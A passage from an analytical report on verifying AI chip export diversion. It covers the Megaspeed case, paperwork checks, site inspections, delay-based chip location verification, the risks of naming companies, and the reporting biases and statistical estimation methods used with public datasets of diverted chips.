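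The first statement, Huang's denial of any evidence, looks worse in hindsight. Huang testified that he had learned of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024, according to The Business Times, and Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in the same month as his denial. An investigation is not proof, so the denial could have been literally true. But Nvidia had a commercial interest in the answer, and Huang has since acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang that began in 2024. An investigator should have given the denial very little weight.

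Huang's admission deserves more weight because it goes against Nvidia's interest. It is also much narrower than it sounds, since he gave no number of chips and identified no smuggler. In the same week, he told Congress that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips. Five days after the Senate hearing, prosecutors alleged that Megaspeed had facilitated diversion. The Straits Times notes that Nvidia has also delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible export violations. Companies face penalties for misleading investors and don't delay such reports lightly, though the delay is not an admission of guilt.

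Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed when the company refused to let visiting Nvidia staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes, according to Jensen Huang's account in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). By his account, the suspicions did not come from public text.

### Following the paperwork

A checker can confirm a lead by picking some chips at random and following their paperwork from the factory to the final data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest first comparing the licence, purchase order, invoice and end-user statement. The checker then compares the transport documents with the receiving warehouse's records to see whether the declared quantity arrived.

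This check adds documents that outsiders never see, and it can expose a careless fraud quickly. If Bright Ridge's invoice listed 64 servers and its warehouse log only 20, someone would have to explain the other 44. The exporter's own staff, BIS or an outside auditor could do the check, although the US government has no system for accrediting such auditors. Avellar and Grunewald don't estimate a price, but they expect language models to do much of the reading, so this should be one of the cheaper checks. It works best for direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries. Once a foreign reseller owns the chips, an auditor may need the cooperation of the reseller or its government to see any records.

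### Inspecting the site

A visit can establish whether the machines exist. Inspectors compare serial numbers with a list, check that the equipment works and look for signs that someone has tampered with the labels. They don't need to check every chip:

*chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)*

Inspecting a random sample of chips is much more likely to expose a large diversion than a small one. If Bright Ridge had diverted 51 of its 512 chips, about 10%, an inspector who asked to see 30 serial numbers at random would have about a 96% chance of choosing at least one missing chip. If only five chips were gone, the chance would be about 26%.

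An on-site inspection depends on having an accurate list of the chips that should be there. Export filings record how many chips a company has received over time, but BIS doesn't generally require companies to keep an inventory of what is on site. Inspectors can also be deceived. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

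BIS already makes such visits, and accredited auditors could too, if they existed. Avellar and Grunewald call inspections effective but labour-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest requiring companies to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They rate this as highly effective, but CSET's researchers consider mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. A company might put the requested serial number on a different chip, though reading the cryptographic key built into the returned chip should make that harder.

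### Asking the chip where it is

The third method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server in a known place. The chip signs its answer with its secret key, so another chip can't easily reply for it. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre and has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres between the chip and the server.

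If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it is no more than about 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in mainland China, which is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. A slow response is much weaker evidence of location, because the chip could be either in China or on a slow or deliberately indirect connection in Johor.

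Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use faster private lines to make a chip seem closer, or take control of one of the trusted servers. The speed of light limits the first method, since even at that speed a reply from China to Singapore would take over 12 milliseconds. A compromised server is a more serious problem because it could report a false delay of any length.

This method adds regular checks without a visit, but a chip that is switched off, in transit or in a warehouse can't respond. Nvidia could not have used it to check the boxed servers at Megaspeed. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they consider high-risk.

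Chip designers such as Nvidia would have to supply the software and set up the servers for location verification. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under US$1 million for the software and US$2.5 million to US$12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The proposed Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification on exported chips. Kozlowskyj (2026) states in *AI Chip Smuggling* that Congress approved the act in March 2026, but only a House committee had approved it.

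CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the delay method did. This strongly supports using the delay method for routine monitoring of many chips. The result is less relevant to an investigator who already suspects one building, especially if the chips there are older models without the new software. CSET recommends adding a small number of inspections.

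Journalists and researchers can't do any of these checks without help from a company or a government. They can visit an address, photograph a building or talk to former employees, but to check a text-based lead they usually have to persuade someone with more access to look.

### Naming a company

A wrong lead can seriously harm a company long before anyone disproves it. Suppliers can stop selling to it, banks can close its accounts, and its data-centre landlord can find another tenant, all without a court hearing. Megaspeed had lost access to Super Micro and Nvidia by mid-2025, more than a year before the US government publicly accused it of anything, and it would have lost that access even if the suspicions had been mistaken.

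Records can also misrepresent individuals, because an investigation can end without fully clearing them. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. But they warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role at the company, and the government barred her from returning. A database that listed her only as "investigated" or only as "cleared" would mislead its readers.

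News organisations normally ask a company for its side before publishing, print the answer, and label what they could not confirm. Reuters, for example, states that it has not verified the espionage allegations against Alice Huang. American prosecutors often refer to uncharged parties by labels such as "Company-1". This protects them only partly, because reporters try to identify them, and a plausible guess can attach the allegation to the wrong firm. Databases need a way to correct mistakes after publication. By the end of 2013, AidData had revised 384 of the African records from its first years of coverage, and its website let outsiders submit corrections and further evidence.

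A sensible chip database would keep raw software flags private, have a person confirm the company's identity from a registration number, and record who has been charged separately from who is only mentioned. Super Micro and Megaspeed both appear throughout the indictment, but prosecutors have charged neither. Passing a weak lead privately to a supplier or an export agency can also be unfair, even if it may seem kinder than publishing it, because the company can't answer an accusation it never sees.

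Publishing even a correct lead can alert the people it describes. According to the December indictment, the messages between Shao and his co-defendant Yih-Shyan Liaw about diverting servers included a link to a 2025 New York Times article about Alice Huang's ties to Jensen Huang.

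## Why well-reported deals are over-represented

Some diversions are much more likely than others to appear in a news story or an indictment. This *reporting bias* affects every list built from public text. It makes the trade look more concentrated in large deals than it is, and it can make a country look worse than others because its companies announce more or its courts publish more.

In the following invented example, 20 large deals and 1,000 small ones carry the same number of chips, but the large deals are 20 times as likely to become public:

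| | Large deals | Small deals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deals | 20 | 1,000 |
| Chips in each | 10,000 | 200 |
| Total chips | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Chance that a deal becomes public | 60% | 3% |
| Public deals | 12 | 30 |
| Chips in public deals | 120,000 | 6,000 |

Anyone who added up the chips in the known deals would conclude that large deals account for 95% of the trade, when they account for only half. The list of known deals might not look biased, since 30 of the 42 are small.

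The example also shows why a detection rate should specify whether it counts deals or chips. The public learns of 4% of the deals but 32% of the chips. An analyst who divided the 126,000 known chips by 4% would estimate a total of about 3 million, more than seven times the true 400,000.

Nobody knows how much more visible large diversions are than smaller ones. Two cases account for about 89% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. If all deals were equally visible, deals of that size would make up roughly 89% of the computing power in the whole trade. If they were 20 times as visible as the rest, as in the example, they would make up about 29%.

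### What owners choose to announce

The best measurements of this bias come from lawful computing, where researchers can estimate the true total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compares its dataset of about 500 systems with public estimates of AI chip production and purchases. The dataset covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025.

Coverage depended heavily on the chip. The dataset included between 20% and 37% of Nvidia's H100s and about 12% of its A100s, but less than 4% of Google's own AI chips and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia and its customers gain from publicity, because a successful project attracts more business. Google installed its chips in its own data centres and had less reason to announce them. Searching for the H100 and A100 by name also contributed a little to the difference.

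The gaps between owners were just as wide:

| Owner | Chips of the H100's generation, by public estimates | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000 to 855,000 | 118,000 | 14% to 25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

For Amazon's cloud business, the paper gives 10% in one place and 0% in another. This is probably because Amazon announced clusters of 20,000 H100s without making clear whether they were on a single site, and the stricter count left them out.

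The dataset therefore contains almost 19 times as many of these chips for Meta as for Google, although the public estimates suggest Meta owned only about twice as many. Epoch AI considers the overall distribution "broadly representative", which may be fair for the split between countries but is clearly wrong for the split between companies.

Companies also tend to announce only their largest systems. A record-breaking machine impresses investors, whereas a list of ordinary ones mostly helps competitors.

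Epoch AI has since retired this dataset in favour of a database of AI data centres (Epoch AI, *GPU clusters*). In September 2026, the new database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power across 86 sites (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). By 3 December, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79% (Epoch AI, *Methodology*).

The new database concentrates on the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and relies heavily on satellite images and local permits, so the increase from 10–20% to 46% does not mean that owners have become more open. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 99 sites, and by its figures the five with the most power account for 28% of the total. A few dozen very large buildings can therefore raise the coverage a lot.

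Satellite images reduce the dependence on publicity because a building with rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation is hard to hide, even if its owner issues no press release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications alone are not enough and that imagery adds independent verification. Its author worked on Epoch AI's project, so this is not an outside endorsement.

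However, imagery worsens the bias towards size. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many data centres under 100 megawatts. The 64 servers in the invented Bright Ridge order would draw about 0.6 megawatts and could go unnoticed in a much larger building. Epoch AI also usually infers which chips a site contains from estimates of what its owner has bought, so it would probably list lawful chips for a building that the owner had filled with smuggled ones.

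### Comparisons between countries

Beraja, Kao and colleagues also rely mainly on announcements in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a study of international sales of facial recognition and similar technology from 2008 to 2021. They started with 1,300 sources cited in a report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and found that 313 described real deals. They then searched the website of every company in the report and news about those companies, which raised the total to 1,377 deals. Adding more surveillance companies from the commercial database Capital IQ brought it to 1,636.

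These steps give a rare measurement of how much investigators' attention affects which deals are found. The think tank's sources contained only 19% of the deals that a wider search found. Chip research probably has the same problem, because a company already in the news, such as Megaspeed, attracts more reporters, who find more records about it.

Research assistants checked the deals by hand. The software's filter seems to have missed few deals described in the sources, since only two of the 206 Google-related sources it rejected described a real one. But this test could not detect sales that nobody announced.

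China came first with 250 reported export deals and the United States second with 215. If American companies were less than about 86% as likely as Chinese ones to announce a sale, the United States would have had more deals.

Beraja and colleagues recognise that American companies might keep quiet about sales to autocracies, but point out that companies do announce awkward deals, including an American one with Kuwait. They also excluded the United States from their comparisons of China with the rest of the world, and the results were very similar. This is good support for their claim that China is an unusually strong exporter, but it can't establish whether China or the United States made more sales.

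The number of customer countries is more reliable evidence. China exported to 83 of the 100 largest economies and the United States to 57. A country counts as soon as one deal becomes public, so hiding some sales affects the result less. The United States would match China only if it had 26 more customer countries where every American deal had stayed hidden.

A less obvious problem is that Beraja and colleagues compare surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots and drones, for which they use official trade statistics that governments compile from customs data rather than press releases. If Chinese companies announced more of their sales than other exporters did, China would appear to specialise in surveillance AI. The measured difference is 47 percentage points, which is too large for a small difference in openness to explain.

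Beraja and colleagues had prices for only about 5% of the deals. A count of deals gives a small contract the same weight as a nationwide camera system, so it doesn't measure how much each country sold.

Lists of chip diversions call for the same caution. Half of the 12 cases on Epoch AI's list rest mainly on American or Singaporean court proceedings, and none rests on a Malaysian, Thai or Chinese prosecution. This is partly because of where prosecutors bring such cases and publish the details. Vietnam and Malaysia also appear often in trade investigations partly because data firms sell their customs records.

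Nobody appears to have measured how much a free press or an active court raises the chance that a diversion becomes public. News data can't easily settle the question. Beraja and colleagues count political unrest using a database of news reports. Strong democracies average 6,669 events each, and other countries average 5,289. Democracies may have more protests, or their newspapers may report more of them. The strong democracies in the sample also have larger economies.

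Researchers who read Chinese can find Chinese AI systems in public text, but the text often omits the facts needed to tell whether export controls applied. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, whose team included Chinese speakers, captured between 10% and 20% of China's AI computing power in every year from 2020 to 2024, about the same share as for the United States. Yet it identified only 3% of ByteDance's chips and none of Tencent's. Chinese announcements often state a system's total performance without naming the chips or giving their number.

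Some of this vagueness may be deliberate. US sanctions often followed Chinese supercomputer announcements, and in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers. The number of Chinese systems that Epoch AI could add to its dataset also fell in 2021 and 2022, though it recovered in 2024.

### Search results, paywalls and missing websites

A pipeline can also miss a deal that somebody has written about. In the AI supply chain dataset that Cen and colleagues built from public documents, about 80% of relationships appear in one document, 12% in two and 8% in three or more. But 35 documents describe Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in April 2026 alone.

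A search is more likely to find a relationship that many documents report. If a search had a 10% chance of finding each document, independently of the others, it would find a deal reported in one document 10% of the time and a deal reported in 35 documents about 97% of the time. In the dataset, incidents, ownership ties and investments tend to have the most repeat coverage, while supply relationships, which include chip sales, have less.

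The search also affects these counts. Cen and colleagues took at most 15 results per month from each general query, in the order Google ranks them for a user in San Francisco. A lawsuit in which music publishers accused Anthropic of illegally downloading more than 20,000 songs appears in only one document for January 2026, though the event was not obscure. Merging reports only within a calendar month adds to the effect by splitting up coverage of a single relationship.

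Paywalls are a particular problem in chip research because subscription newspapers and news agencies produce much of the original reporting. A program that can't open an article may still find a free summary and record the deal, but it might get the details wrong. For example, two summaries of Bloomberg's work on Megaspeed disagree about what the 50,000 chips were missing from.

Some companies drop out before a search begins. Köse and colleagues started with more than 800,000 firms in industries possibly relevant to semiconductors. They kept those whose description in a business database contained a word such as "semiconductor" or "wafer", which left 21,245. Of these, 8,538 had their own websites, and only about 1,300 ended up in the network. Many of the others may have had no ties to the rest of the group, but the early steps would remove most chip intermediaries regardless of their ties.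 A server reseller that called itself a computer wholesaler would fail the keyword test, as would any firm with no description. Köse and colleagues suspect that the business database introduced more bias than the web archive.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of all the fish they caught the first time. The same reasoning can apply to two lists of cases.

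Suppose that prosecutors have 40 diversion cases and reporters have 30, with 12 cases on both lists. The prosecutors have found 12 of the reporters' 30 cases, or 40%. If they have also found 40% of all cases, their 40 cases imply a total of 100:

*total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100*

The two lists contain 58 different cases between them, so 42 would still be unknown.

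This calculation assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. But reporters read indictments, and if they follow up the prosecutors' cases instead of finding their own, the overlap might rise to 20 while the lists stay the same length. The estimate would then fall to 60, with only ten cases unknown, even though the true number of diversions had not changed.

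This is a serious problem for chips. In four of the five enforcement cases with known dates, no major press report is known to have preceded the official announcement. An analyst could count only articles published before the charges, but the overlap might then be zero, leaving the formula with no answer. Prosecutors may also follow up newspaper stories, which would create the same problem in reverse.

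Mistakes in matching names bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If software failed to match four of the 12 shared cases, the overlap would appear to be eight and the estimate would rise to 150.

The method can fail badly even when the lists are independent. Suppose reporters and prosecutors separately search for the 1,020 deals in the opening example, and each group finds 60% of the large deals and 3% of the small ones. Each list would have 42 deals, and about eight would be on both, nearly all of them large. The formula would then estimate a total of about 218 deals, roughly a fifth of the true number. The estimate is too low because both groups find large deals more easily than small ones, which increases the overlap.

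Estimating the numbers of large and small deals separately solves this in theory, giving 20 large deals and 1,000 small ones. But the two lists would share just under one small deal on average. The estimate for small deals would be 900 if they shared one and 450 if they shared two, and there would be no estimate if they shared none.

Nobody appears to have published a two-list estimate of chip diversion. The nearest real example is a comparison of Köse and colleagues' website-based network with a commercial database. The two contained 1,692 and 3,031 supply links between the same 493 companies, with 380 in both. The formula gives a total of about 13,500 links, more than two-thirds of which would be in neither source.

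That figure is a rough estimate. Companies that disclose a customer in their financial filings are probably more likely to name it on their websites too, which would make the estimate too low. Links that the software extracted wrongly would have no match in the database, which would make it too high. The two sources share more links than two sets placed at random would, but so would two independent samples of real links, so the overlap doesn't show whether the sources are independent.

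### A crawler that estimates what it has missed

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and follows their links. Qi, Qi and Wagh (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery*, tested one that tries to identify gaps in its map of an industry after each round, such as a type of equipment with few known makers. It then searches trade directories for pages that might fill them.

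The test covered makers of semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Qi and colleagues assembled a yardstick of 195 companies from industry rankings, membership lists and trade shows, then ran the crawler for five rounds from 48 starting pages. They compared it with three simpler crawlers:

| Method | Pages read | Companies found | On the yardstick | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-seeking crawler | 144 | 115 | 19 | 16.5% | 9.7% |
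| Follow links in order | 213 | 160 | 20 | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| Follow the most productive pages | 213 | 236 | 18 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Follow links and extract, without looking for gaps | 213 | 160 | 20 | 12.5% | 10.3% |

The gap-seeking crawler found almost as many of the companies on the reference list from a third fewer pages, but every method missed about nine in ten. The precision figures are probably too low, because a real supplier counts as an error if it isn't on the list. Recall may also be too low, because Qi and colleagues required a nearly exact match between names. But the list included companies from the crawler's own starting pages, which should have made the test easier.

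The crawler estimated its coverage with a formula that ecologists use to count species. It compares how many things turned up in only one round with how many turned up in exactly two:

*estimated total = number found + (found once)² / (2 × found twice)*

If most discoveries turn up only once, many more probably remain to be found. The crawler had found 664 companies, products, industry sectors and places, of which 587 appeared once and 51 appeared twice. The estimated total was therefore 664 + 587² / 102, or about 4,042, of which the crawler had found 16.4%.

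Qi and colleagues describe the difference between this 16.4% and the 9.7% on the yardstick as the estimator's error, but the comparison is not very meaningful because the first figure covers everything on the map and the second covers only companies. The uncertainty range of 469 to 1,035 also seems wrong, since it excludes the estimate of 4,042 and starts below the 664 things already found. A different method in the same paper gives a total of 1,136. The estimator was right that most of the industry was missing, but its percentage is unreliable.

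The five rounds of crawling took 22 minutes and cost about four cents in language-model use, so a bigger crawl would take little time or money. It would probably find many more companies but perhaps not many more deals, since only two of the 542 relationships on the final map were supply links between named companies. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that no crawler can find a firm with almost no web presence, so their estimate covers only companies that can be found on the web.

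### Reducing the bias

Searching in local languages is the easiest improvement, and AidData already does this by adding the borrowing country's language. A search in only English and Chinese would miss a Vietnamese company notice or a Thai court report. Adding local languages reduces the bias towards countries whose news reaches the English-language press. It helps little with vague announcements, as the Chinese supercomputer data show, and does not help with deals that nobody reported.

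Random audits would reduce the effect of investigators' attention, because a company's chance of being inspected wouldn't depend on whether it had been in the news. Suppose 5,000 companies in a country import servers, and inspectors choose 200 at random and find that six have diverted some. That is 3%, which suggests that about 150 of the 5,000 have done so, with a plausible range of 55 to 320.

A purely random audit is bad at finding rare, very large cases. If 20 of the 5,000 companies accounted for most of the diverted chips, the sample would have a 44% chance of including none of them. Inspecting every very large importer and a random sample of the rest would be better. Either way, the inspectors need a full list of importers and the power to enter their premises. Journalists could instead choose companies at random from a public register and search equally hard for each one. This would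 reduce the bias from their own attention, but they would still depend on what other people had written.

Weighting is meant to correct the total after the search. Each small deal in the opening example has a 3% chance of becoming public, so each one that does should count as about 33 deals. Each large deal that becomes public should count as 1.7. Applying these weights to the 42 known deals gives exactly the right total of 400,000 chips.

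Weighting works in this example because the chances of detection are given, but nobody knows them for real diversions. If an analyst assumed that small deals became public 1% of the time instead of 3%, the same 30 deals would represent 600,000 chips instead of 200,000. Weighting also magnifies errors in the records. Even at 3%, a single false report of a small deal would add about 6,700 chips to the total. Weighting can reduce the bias towards large deals, but only with good estimates of how likely each kind of deal is to become public. Random audits are probably the best way to get those estimates.

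If researchers published how they searched, readers could better interpret the deals already found, though this would not uncover more deals. A report that lists no cases in Thailand means much more if the researchers read 2,000 Thai documents than if they never searched in Thai. A useful account would include the search terms, languages, dates and registers, the number of pages read, and the searches that found nothing.

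Publishing too much detail can make sources less open, so Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese computer clusters. But researchers can publish how many pages they read in each language without identifying those pages.

None of these methods can count deals that left no text. Suppose the opening example also included 50 deals of 4,000 chips each, arranged in private conversations and shipped under descriptions that did not reveal the diversion. Perfect weights would still produce a total of 400,000 chips, although the true number would be 600,000. Comparing two lists would also miss these deals, because they had no chance of appearing on either list.

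In principle, researchers could estimate how many chips are missing by subtracting the chips they can locate from the number manufactured. At present, the remainder is far too large for this to work. Epoch AI's database of data centres leaves about 54% of the world's AI computing power unlocated, with a range of 21% to 70%, while its central estimate of smuggling into China was equivalent to about 3% of the world total. Smuggled chips would therefore barely change the unlocated share, even if none of them could be located.
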